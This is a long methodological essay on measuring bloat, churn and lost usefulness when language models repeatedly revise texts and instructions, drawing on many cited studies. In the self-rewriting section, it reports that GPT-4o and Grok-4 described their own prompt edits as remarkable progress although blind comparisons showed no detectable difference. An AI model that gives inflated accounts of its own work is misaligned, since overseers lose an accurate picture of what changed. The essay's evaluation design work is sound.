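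In the invented example below, people or models compare three revised drafts with their originals. The content and length effects are what content and length each add to the total that the logistic function converts into a win rate. A win rate above 50% means the revision is preferred more often than the original.

| Revision | Content effect | Length effect | Uncorrected win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
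|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: padding that impresses the judges | 0 | +0.5 | 62% | 50% |
| B: a useful section buried in padding | +0.4 | −0.8 | 40% | 60% |
| C: a useful section with little padding | +0.4 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

An editor who used only the uncorrected win rate would accept revision A, which contains nothing of value. The length-controlled win rate alone would lead the editor to accept revision B, although most judges preferred the original. Together, the two results for B suggest keeping the new section and cutting the text around it.

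Revision C looks good on both measures, but a length effect of zero can be the sum of two opposite effects. Longer text might impress the judges by 0.5 and tire them by the same amount. Neither win rate would show this, but a reader test could. The new section is worth its length if readers of C answer more questions correctly in the same time. If they answer the same number correctly but take twice as long, the revision is bloat, even though 60% of judges preferred it.

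## Which measures track a real loss of usefulness?

In a loop that keeps adding text, length, caveats and repetition tend to rise together. If readers also do worse with each draft, all three will seem to predict the loss, even if only one of them causes it. In this invented example, a new group of readers answers questions about each draft of a report:

| Draft | Words | Caveats | Repeated sentences | Correct answers |
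|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 600 | 4 | 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 700 | 5 | 3 | 76% |
| 3 | 800 | 7 | 4 | 75% |
| 4 | 900 | 8 | 6 | 72% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10 | 7 | 71% |

The correlation with correct answers is −0.99 for length, −0.97 for caveats and −1.00 for repeated sentences. It is also −0.99 for the draft number, which can't itself confuse readers. These correlations therefore don't show which feature caused the decline, and a researcher who had counted only caveats might wrongly blame them for all of it.

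Comparing the changes from one draft to the next gives a different result. Correct answers fell by 1 point in rounds that added one repeated sentence and by 3 points in rounds that added two. But they fell by 3 points in rounds that added one caveat and by only 1 point in rounds that added two. Every round added 100 words, so length can't explain why correct answers fell more in some rounds than in others.

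Comparing the changes from round to round removes the shared upward trend, but five changes are too few to rely on. A round that adds repeated sentences may also make a change that nobody counted, such as moving the main figure to a later page. More texts would reduce the effect of chance but wouldn't solve this problem. The low ratings that Gooding and colleagues found for documents with large insertions have the same weakness.

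### Adding the same number of words of each fault

An experiment can separate the faults by adding them to the same text one at a time. For the billing instructions, a researcher could write four versions, each 100 words longer than the original:

- repetition: the existing rules in different words
- caveats: warnings that don't specify any action
- conflicting rules: instructions that clash with existing ones
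- irrelevant matter: for example, a history of the billing department

The assistant then handles the same chats under the original and each longer version. Suppose it handles 80% correctly with the original, 79% with the repetition, 78% with the irrelevant text, 74% with the caveats and 60% with the conflicting rules. The 2-point drop with the irrelevant text is a rough estimate of the effect of 100 extra words by themselves. The drop is 4 points larger with the caveats and 18 points larger with the conflicting rules. If all four longer versions had scored about 74%, length would be the most likely cause.

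Each fault needs several differently worded passages, since one unlucky sentence could decide the result. The passages should go in the same places in every version, because a model may treat the start and end of a prompt differently from the middle. A fifth version with 100 useful words would show whether the test can detect an improvement. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% requires about 1,090 independent chats per version, though reusing the same chats for every version usually reduces that number.

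One 100-word addition can hold ten short rules and another three long warnings, so researchers should report how many separate items each addition contains as well as its word count.

Some experiments cover parts of this design. Leviathan and colleagues padded a prompt with full stops until it was as long as a repeated prompt, and only the repetition helped. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews work by Wang and Sun, who kept the input at a fixed length while increasing the number of items a model had to track. The model read a stream of updates and had to give each item's latest value. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two items but right less than 5% of the time with 46, so a text can become much harder to use without getting longer. A draft that leaves an old figure next to its replacement may cause similar confusion.

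The content of filler can also matter more than its length. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) describes a trial by Prasad on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In 80,433 tests of six models, whether the earlier conversation contained agreement or correction made a substantially bigger difference than its length. The trial has not been peer reviewed. None of these three experiments compares caveats, repetition and conflicts within one text, so we can't use them to rank the faults by harm.

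### When models rewrote their own instructions

Stroganov studied 54 runs in which six models rewrote their own system prompts, the instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Every run began with an empty prompt. In each round, the model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations that it designed itself, and then adopted the draft, rejected it or declared that it had finished. Stroganov capped most runs at 20 versions but extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

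Each model did three runs with each of three instructions: to create a better version of itself, to create a happier version, or to do whatever it liked. Each model decided what "better" meant. When a model was trying to improve itself, its prompt changed in one of several ways.

GPT-5.1 kept most of its old wording and added to it. Its prompts grew from about 800 words in the first version to 2,400 by the twentieth.

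GPT-4o mostly replaced words. Its prompts stayed between about 200 and 300 words, but roughly 30% of the distinct words were new in each revision. In version 50 of the longest run, it kept the same eight sections, changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", and described the changes as a "remarkable evolution".

Grok-4 made small additions to a stable list of values. One new version added only the words "health literacy", yet Grok-4 described it as "a genuine step forward".

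Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after one or two versions. Over all its runs, it rejected 72% of its own drafts, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. It also ran about 14 test conversations per version, while GPT-4o ran about three.

#### The blind audit

To check whether the adopted changes made a difference, Stroganov had each model answer questions from its own tests under the older and the newer prompt. A copy of the same model, following the older prompt, then blindly chose the better answer. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its choice changed with the order, the comparison counted as undecided.

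The audit covered only the runs with the instruction to improve. It left out Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available.

| Model | What happened to the prompt | Newer better | Older better | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Stopped early | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stopped early | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | Small additions | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | Tripled in length | 3 | 8 | 7 |
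| GPT-4o | Heavy churn, stable length | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1's results suggest that bloat did harm. The judge repeatedly preferred the more concise answer from the older prompt, mostly on ordinary requests, but the score of 8 to 3 could easily be chance. If the two prompts were equally good and the comparisons were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). The evidence is weaker still because the 18 comparisons come from only nine changes, so they aren't fully independent.

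The loss also appeared at GPT-5.1's first change, from no prompt to its first prompt. Two of the comparisons tested this change, and the first prompt lost both. Without them, the score is 6 to 3, with 7 undecided. The first prompt had about 800 words, so length could still be the cause, but these losses suggest that the trouble began before many rounds of growth.

The length limit could also explain the preference for shorter answers. Stroganov limited each answer to 800 tokens. If the newer prompt led to longer answers, some may have reached the limit and ended abruptly, which would have counted against them.

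GPT-4o's twenty undecided comparisons are hard to interpret. A judge choosing at random would pick the same answer in both orders about half the time. GPT-4o never did, which suggests that it chose by position and took little notice of content. Its rewording may have made no difference to the answers, but such a judge would have missed a difference anyway. The second judge, GPT-4o without any self-written prompt, has the same weakness.

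Claude Opus's good score comes mainly from its first prompts. Six of its ten comparisons were between a new prompt and no prompt, and the new prompt won five of those. Opus stopped early, so only four comparisons tested later changes. The newer prompt won two of these and lost one, and one was undecided.

The models being tested were the only judges, and Stroganov did not compare early prompts directly with late ones on an outside test. Twenty changes that are each too small to detect could add up to a large one. The models also differ in much more than how their prompts grew, so comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o can't show whether accretion is worse than churn. The audit does show that a model's description of a change is no guide to its value, since GPT-4o and Grok-4 praised edits that they couldn't reliably distinguish when judging blind.

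Across the five models, the first self-written prompt (draft 0) beat no prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons and lost in 5, with 2 undecided. Draft 0 is therefore not always the right baseline for a set of instructions. Testing the model with no instructions shows whether draft 0 was itself useful.

### When a shorter text did worse

In one of Stroganov's runs with the instruction to be happier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 371 words to 50 and then to 8. It tried the 50-word and 8-word versions in more than 15 situations and found no loss of ability. This result is plausible for general conversation, which the model can already handle without instructions. Cutting does more damage when the text contains information that the model needs and can't get elsewhere.

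Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, give an example from Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps a file of useful strategies and code from earlier tasks. The model rewrites the whole file as it goes along. On AppWorld, a test in which models use simulated apps such as email, the file grew for 60 steps and then shrank abruptly:

| File | Tokens | Accuracy |
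|---|---|---|
| No file | – | 63.7% |
| After step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7% |
| After step 61 | 122 | 57.1% |

Zhang and colleagues describe a rewrite that removed 99.3% of the tokens, after which accuracy fell by 9.6 points. They call this context collapse. A measure that treated every reduction in length as an improvement would have given this revision an excellent score.

Losing useful content can't explain the whole fall, because the short file did 6.6 points worse than no file. The summary may have been misleading, or the difference may be partly chance, since this is a single case with no margin of error given. The long file used 18,282 tokens to gain only 3 points over no file. Much of it may have been bloat, but deleting nearly everything at once doesn't show which parts were useful.

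Zhang and colleagues therefore store the file as separate items and edit only the relevant ones. Each item has a record of how often the model marked it as helpful or harmful, and the system removes items with very similar embeddings. On agent tasks, their method did 10.6% better on average than the alternatives they tested. They conclude that models work best with long, detailed contexts. However, their method also changes how the model reflects on its mistakes and how it makes edits, so the improvement doesn't show that length itself helps. The helpfulness marks come from the same model that uses the file, so a deletion test would be a stronger check of usefulness.

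### Instruction files that cost more without doing more

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files like those dos Santos and colleagues audited for conflicts help coding agents work on a project. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular projects and on 138 tasks from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Software tests determined whether the agent had completed each task.

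Averaged over the four agents, the success rates were:

| Tasks | No file | File written by a model | File written by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular projects | 48.8% | 48.3% | – |
| Less-known projects | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither the developers' files nor the models' files made a significant difference compared with no file, although the developers' files did significantly better than the models' (p = 0.038). The models' files raised the cost per task by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

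The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned a software tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the project. The files would therefore have scored highly on a measure of how well an agent follows its instructions, even though the extra work cost money and didn't lead to more completed tasks.

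The evidence on cost is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study that found efficiency gains in agents based on OpenAI's Codex. According to the same paper, that study did not control for how the agents received the information.

#### Length, deletion and redundancy in the files

The developers' files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words. Gloaguen and colleagues grouped the results by file length and found no clear relationship between length and either success or cost. This comparison is observational, because long and short files belong to different projects, and a complicated project may need a longer file. Still, it is evidence against using word count alone to decide which file to cut.

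They then ran something close to a deletion test, removing one type of content at a time from the files written by models and running GPT-5.2 on the tasks again.

| Content removed | Success, less-known projects | Cost per task | Success, popular projects | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | $0.47 | 54.4% | $0.33 |
| How to run tests | 66.7% | $0.37 | 57.7% | $0.28 |
| Project overview | 62.3% | $0.40 | 54.2% | $0.30 |
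| Tools and setup | 63.8% | $0.48 | 53.7% | $0.27 |

None of the changes in success was significant. Removing the advice on tests lowered the cost significantly on both sets of tasks, by 21% and 16%. Removing the advice on tools lowered it significantly only on the popular projects. By this standard, the advice on tests was probably bloat, and it did harm by causing extra work rather than by taking up space.

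Removing the project overview from the files for the less-known projects lowered success by 5.8 percentage points, or eight tasks out of 138. This drop could be chance (p = 0.15), but the test was too small to rule out that the overview helps. In a separate analysis, the files didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

The most informative result on repetition comes from Gloaguen and colleagues, who suspected that model-written files mostly repeated the project's documentation. When they deleted all the other documentation and retested three of the four agents, the same type of file now improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than developer-written files. Whether the content was redundant depended on what else the agent could read, which a repetition score for the file alone can't measure.

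These experiments used only Python projects, with one attempt per task, and judged the code only by whether it passed its tests. The extra testing and exploration raised the cost, but they might also have made the code safer or faster, which the experiments didn't measure.

### More rules, fewer followed

A revision that adds instructions gives the model more to do, even if every instruction is sensible. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list. When the list had 500 words, even the best model included only 68% of them.

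That limit is out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeats the test on models from 2026, which included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems, and its results haven't been peer reviewed.

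An instruction to include a word is easy to follow because it hardly affects the rest of the report, but other rules are much harder to combine. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models with 1 to 12 rules at a time, drawn from 36 types. A typical set might require exactly three paragraphs, ban the letter "e" and limit the length of every word. A program checked each rule. GPT-5.5 did best, but once there were seven rules, it followed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

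GPT-5.5's two results are less contradictory than they look. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still misses about 50 of them, so it has failed if every word is essential. When failures are independent, the chance of following all the rules is the chance of following each one multiplied together:

P(all n rules followed) = p<sup>n</sup>

Here p is the chance of following any one rule. Small error rates become large ones as the number of rules increases:

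| Rules | All followed if p = 95% | All followed if p = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 80 | 2% | 45% |

Vasileva found that failures to follow different rules were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of rules. The average chance of following each rule also fell, from about 71% with one rule to 41% with eight. Having the model check and correct its answer let it handle only one or two more rules, so another round of self-criticism won't make up for many extra rules.

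Eliav tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, with between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed them all, whether the rules were in a list, a table or ordinary prose. A model can follow most of the rules and still fail to follow them all, as the table above shows. An evaluation should therefore report both the share of rules followed and the share of answers that follow every rule.

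#### Why counting rules isn't enough

The number of rules is a poor measure of load if the rules differ in difficulty. Kutomanov tried to avoid this problem by using identical tasks. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, had to replace certain words in a meaningless text, with one rule for each word. It could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when the words to replace appeared most often in the text. The number of rules a model can handle therefore depends on how often it has to apply them.

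In most of these tests, every rule applies to every answer. But a billing assistant might have a rule about outdated records, which matters only in chats where a record may be outdated. Adding ten rules for rare situations may do less damage than adding two that affect every reply, though someone would have to test this on the assistant's real chats.

The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a test based on real agent applications, average 1,723 words and about 11.9 rules. Models generally did worse on instructions with more words or more rules. But longer instructions usually contain more rules and may also describe harder tasks, so the results can't show whether length, the number of rules or task difficulty caused the decline.

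A longer prompt can also improve compliance. Kutomanov describes a test called MMMT-IF, in which models received rules at different points in a long conversation. On average, models followed 22.3 percentage points more of the rules when all of them were repeated at the end. The repetition made the prompt longer and more redundant, but the models no longer had to search the conversation for the rules.

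The measured loss also depends on what checks the answers. In work by Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov reviews, models had to follow ten instructions at once. According to a model acting as judge, 65.7% of the answers followed all ten, but according to a program, only 21.3% did. A loop that uses a model to check compliance could therefore miss most of the damage from adding rules.

These experiments don't measure the harm from contradictory rules. Vasileva's main results exclude sets of rules that no answer could satisfy, and Vasileva used 444 impossible tests separately to study which rule a model would give up. Rules and conflicts should be counted separately, since even compatible rules become hard to follow together.

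### The measures side by side

The table shows how researchers have tested each measure against something outside the text, such as correct answers, completed tasks or people's judgements. The last column lists questions that these studies leave open.

| Measure | Test against usefulness | Result | Not tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Gooding and colleagues: people rated revised documents | Larger insertions went with lower ratings | Adding different material of equal length |
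| Length | Gloaguen and colleagues: agents completed coding tasks | No clear relationship with success or cost | Lengthening the same file |
| Churn | Stroganov: GPT-4o judged answers under its old and new prompts | All 20 comparisons undecided | An outside judge, or early versions against late ones |
| Information density | Adams and colleagues: people chose among summaries of nearly equal length | The second of five, each denser than the last, got the most votes | Instructions and long reports |
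| Repetition within a text | Leviathan and colleagues: models answered questions after reading a prompt twice | Often helped models that answered without reasoning first | Repetition that builds up over rounds |
| Repetition of other sources | Gloaguen and colleagues: agents worked with and without other documentation | Files written by models helped when the other documentation was gone | Reports for human readers |
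| Caveats and hedges | Steyvers and colleagues: people judged whether answers were correct | Wording that matched the model's confidence improved their judgements | Adding empty caveats to a text |
| Contradictions | dos Santos and colleagues, and Mason: audits of instructions | Found conflicts but didn't measure their effect on behaviour | Harm from adding one conflicting rule |
| Number of rules | Vasileva and Eliav: programs checked answers | Fewer answers followed every rule as rules increased | Rules that apply only in some cases |
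| Lost content | Zhang and colleagues: a model used a file before and after it collapsed | Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1% | Which of the lost items mattered |
| Critic's own score | Pan and colleagues: people rated the same essays | GPT-3.5's scores stayed high while human ratings fell | Current models |

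## How should a loop be set up so that bloat can be detected?

Many of the untested questions in the table above could be answered by anyone who runs a loop, keeps all the drafts and has a good test of usefulness. For the billing instructions, the procedure could look like this:

1. Before the first round, write the usefulness test and hide it from the critic and the reviser. Decide which comparison matters most and how large a loss would be unacceptable.
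2. Test draft 0 twice, to see how much the results vary when the text stays the same.
3. Run the loop several times from each starting text, with the same model, prompts and number of rounds.
4. Save every draft and every critique, along with the prompts, the model version and its settings.
5. Test all the drafts together on the same customer chats.
6. Compare each draft with its predecessor and with draft 0, and report each difference with an interval.

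Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, included a check like step 2 when measuring whether extra training had made models less safe. Each model answered the same questions twice, and on one set of questions the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although nothing had changed. Results for the same model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is a good reason to test all the drafts together.

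Kaplan also trained models on known amounts of harmful advice to see how large a change the questions could detect. The equal-length insertion experiment can similarly check how sensitive a test of a text is. If a test can't detect the damage from a rule that forces the assistant to invent answers, it is unlikely to detect ordinary bloat.

The saved critiques help to explain a bad round. If the reviser wrote a harmful sentence in response to a criticism, the critic's prompt may need changing. Otherwise, the problem lies with the reviser.

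Several runs from one starting text show how much the outcome depends on chance, but they aren't independent evidence about texts in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in reading tests that ask many questions about each passage. On one such test, accounting for related questions tripled the standard error. Ten runs from each of five texts may therefore provide much less evidence than one run from each of fifty texts.

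### Paired differences

Suppose the assistant handles 200 chats under draft 0 and the same 200 under draft 5:

| | Draft 5 correct | Draft 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 0 correct | 140 | 20 |
| Draft 0 wrong | 10 | 30 |

Correct replies fall from 160 to 150, or by 5 percentage points. To calculate the interval, score each chat +1 if only draft 5 got it right, −1 if only draft 0 did, and 0 otherwise:

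standard error = √(variance of the scores / number of chats)

The difference between the drafts has a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% interval from −10.3 to +0.3. If each draft had handled a different set of 200 chats, the interval would run from −13.2 to +3.2. Using the same chats narrows the interval because some chats are hard under any draft, and that difficulty cancels out in the comparison.

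The interval includes zero, so the fall could be chance, but it also includes a loss of 10 points. Reporting only "no significant difference" would leave out that possible loss. According to Kaplan, the smallest change that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 7.6 points. Halving that figure would take four times as many chats.

Comparing each draft with the previous one and with draft 0 gives 19 different comparisons over ten rounds. At the usual 5% level, about one of them would look significant even if no draft had changed in usefulness. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can correct for this. Naming one main comparison in advance, normally the final draft against draft 0, also helps.

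### How many blind comparisons are enough?

Suppose that people who compare draft 0 with a later draft really do choose the later one 40% of the time. Miller gives a formula for the number of comparisons needed to detect a difference, which in this case simplifies to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and the difference from an even split is 0.10. The number of comparisons needed is therefore (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.24 / 0.10², or 189 after rounding up.

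A smaller study could easily miss the decline. If the later draft won 20 of 50 comparisons, the 95% interval would run from 26% to 54%, which includes an even split. With 100 comparisons, a result of exactly 40% would be borderline, and if the true win rate were 40%, the result would be higher than that about half the time by chance.

The estimate of 189 comparisons assumes that every comparison has a winner and uses a different starting text. If raters can't decide in a fifth of cases, the number rises to about 237. Using each text for five comparisons also raises the number needed, because raters tend to agree about the same text. With a correlation of 0.2 between those comparisons, it rises from 189 to 189 × (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 340, spread over 68 texts. At ten minutes per comparison and $25 an hour, 340 comparisons cost about $1,400.

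### Why comparing neighbouring drafts isn't enough

A loop can do serious damage in steps that are each too small to detect. Suppose each draft wins 48% of comparisons with its predecessor. Detecting that difference would take about 4,900 comparisons per round. If the preferences add up on the logistic scale used earlier for win rates, draft 10 would win only 31% of comparisons with draft 0, and about 50 comparisons would detect that.

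Medical researchers call a similar problem biocreep. Some trials test only whether a new treatment is no more than slightly worse than the standard one. As Beryl and Vach (2011) explain in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, a slightly inferior treatment can then become the standard for the next trial, and the losses accumulate. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the permitted loss partly on the original treatment's results. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the problem by testing all the versions in one trial. Texts can easily be tested the same way, since draft 0 is easy to keep.

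Comparing neighbouring drafts is still useful for locating a sudden drop in quality. If draft 6 is much worse than draft 0, these comparisons can show whether most of the damage happened in one round.

### Three controls

A fall in usefulness shows that something went wrong but not which part of the loop caused it. Three extra runs, each with one change to the usual loop, can help identify the cause.

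**The loop should start from a text that readers have already judged good.** Such a text has little to fix, so if it still grows a lot, missing content probably isn't the reason. The readers' judgement should come from a test separate from the main one. Texts chosen for high scores on the main test will include some that scored well by luck, and their scores would tend to fall on a second test even without revision.

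In a **rewrite without a critique**, the model receives the same text and task for the same number of rounds, but only a general request to revise. The difference between these results and the full loop's is the effect of the criticism. Kaplan used a similar control, comparing models trained on harmful advice with copies trained on correct advice. One model originally refused 87% of harmful requests, 79% after training on correct advice and 62% after training on harmful advice. The drop from 87% to 79% was within the noise, but comparing only the 87% and 62% figures could have overstated the effect of the harmful advice.

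To test whether the improvements needed extra words, the loop can be run with the same critic but a reviser told to keep the length constant, so that it has to cut something to make room for anything it adds. This instruction may also make the reviser choose more carefully what to include, so a better result than the usual loop gives doesn't prove that length alone was the problem.

These invented results show how the controls work together, assuming enough chats to make the differences reliable:

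| Run | Growth factor | Correct replies, draft 0 | Correct replies, final draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loop | 2.0 | 80% | 78% |
| Usual loop, good starting text | 1.9 | 92% | 87% |
| Rewrite without critique | 1.2 | 80% | 81% |
| Constant length | 1.0 | 80% | 85% |

The criticism caused most of the growth, since the text grew much less without it. But some of the criticism was useful, because the text improved by 5 points when its length was held constant. The good text grew almost as much as the ordinary text, so the loop seems to add material whether or not the text needs it.

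Wu and colleagues combined the first two controls by having GPT-5.5 rewrite published abstracts without a critic. Their Gemini judge found few needless edits, rating unnecessary change at 1.5 after one round and 1.6 after ten on a scale from 1 to 5. They didn't run a loop with a critic on the same abstracts, so the experiment can't show whether criticism would have led to more needless edits.

### When a measure becomes a target

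A reviser can meet a numerical target without improving the text. Suppose it has to cut draft 2 of the billing instructions from 59 words to 45. Deleting "If the record does not show the answer, say so and pass the customer to a person" brings it to 42. The deletion also removes the conflict with the rule to always give an answer, so two measures improve. But the assistant is no longer told to admit that it doesn't know.

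A target for the number of caveats can lead to overclaiming. For example, deleting "probably" from "Your payment will probably arrive tomorrow" removes a hedge, but the company is then promising a date it can't guarantee.

Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, warns of similar problems when models revise answers to follow rules on format, length and content. A score that measures only compliance can miss repetition, incoherent wording and grammatical errors. Park also found that rewriting a whole answer often lost good parts of the earlier version, so Park's system changes only selected parts. By the system's own evaluation, the final answer still scored higher than the first on just 11,686 of 30,000 tasks (39%), though some of the first answers may have left little to improve.

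A length limit is safer when the reviser also has a list of units it must keep. The hidden usefulness test then shows whether the shorter text is still useful.

### Can a loop correct its length when told the number?

Language models are poor at judging how much they have written. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, 2026) had three small models write 1,000 summaries, with targets of 100 to 400 tokens, then asked each model to estimate the length of its own summaries. The estimates were further off for longer summaries. A word counter is therefore a more reliable way to measure each draft than a critic's estimate.

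Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested what happens when the feedback is always right. In one set of 480 tasks, 19 models had to write texts with an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and include three to five required words or phrases. After each failure, software told the model its word count, how many words to add or delete, and which phrases were missing. The model had up to eight rounds to correct the text. The table shows the share of tasks completed by each stage for some of the models:

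| Model | Draft 0 | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 25.1% | 77.0% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 14.0% | 15.6% |

The average after eight rounds was 42% across all 19 models. It was 47% on a second set of tasks, which required certain words, often in certain positions. It was 77% on a third set, which fixed the number of sentences and either banned words or limited sentence length.

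The differences didn't come only from the first drafts. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same first drafts, all written by Llama, Llama succeeded 76% of the time and Qwen 17%.

In 85% of the failed exact-length runs, the model returned an exact copy of an earlier draft. Hiding the earlier drafts and feedback made two models much more likely to produce something new, but most of those runs still failed. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose from 11% to 22%, and GLM-4 9B's from 3% to 8%. Jiang and colleagues also continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 rounds, but only 12 succeeded.

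Most loops don't need an exact word count. A 203-word answer to a request for 200 words counts as a failure here but would be fine in practice, so these figures may understate how well the weaker models stay within a range.

Success also didn't guarantee that the content survived. In an additional check of two models, Qwen3.7 Plus's success rate fell from 43% to 31% when success also required keeping every named entity, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell only from 88% to 85%. But Llama's rate fell to 42% when an automatic contradiction score also had to not rise. Even a tiny rise counted as a failure, so the drop to 42% probably overstates the damage.

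Xiao and colleagues gave the model the count earlier, by inserting the current length at the end of each sentence as it wrote. When Qwen3-8B summarised government reports, the share of its outputs within 10 words of the target rose from 6% to 48%, and another model rated their quality almost the same as before.

With token counts, 37% of the same model's answers to general questions came within 10 tokens of the target, up from 9%, but the quality score fell from 7.83 to 6.78. The average miss stayed at about 60 tokens, so some answers must have missed by more than before. Further training on answers with length counts restored quality.

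If software counts the words, one of the strongest models can therefore correct a draft's length within a few rounds. With a weaker model, it is safer to reject drafts outside the permitted range than to keep asking for corrections. Neither approach shows whether the reviser cut the right words.

### Cheap alarms and the checks that should follow

Software can watch for warning signs in every round, which leaves the expensive tests for drafts that look suspicious. A reasonable set would be:

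| Alarm | What to do next |
|---|---|
| The draft is over 25% longer than draft 0 | Test usefulness against draft 0, then use the deletion test on the added passages |
| Over a quarter of the inserted words repeat existing units | Ask a person whether the repetition helps, as a summary might |
| A round adds or removes caveats or hedges | Check the evidence for each claim, then test cases where the wording matters |
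| A new unit seems to conflict with an old one | Construct a case in which both apply and see what happens |
| A unit has disappeared | Ask a person whether the reader needs it |
| A draft is identical to an earlier one | Stop the loop and run the usefulness test |

The choice of alarms and the 25% thresholds are untested judgements. A team could adjust both by running the alarms on old drafts whose usefulness it has already measured. The thresholds are too loose if the alarms miss many harmful revisions, and the alarms save no work if nearly every draft sets one off.

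A loop that stops early under the edit-distance rule still needs the final comparison with draft 0.

Some harmful revisions, such as one that swaps a correct figure for a wrong one, will raise no alarm, so it is worth testing a random sample of the rounds that raised none. If none of 30 such rounds did harm, the true share of harmful rounds among those without an alarm could still be as high as about 10%.
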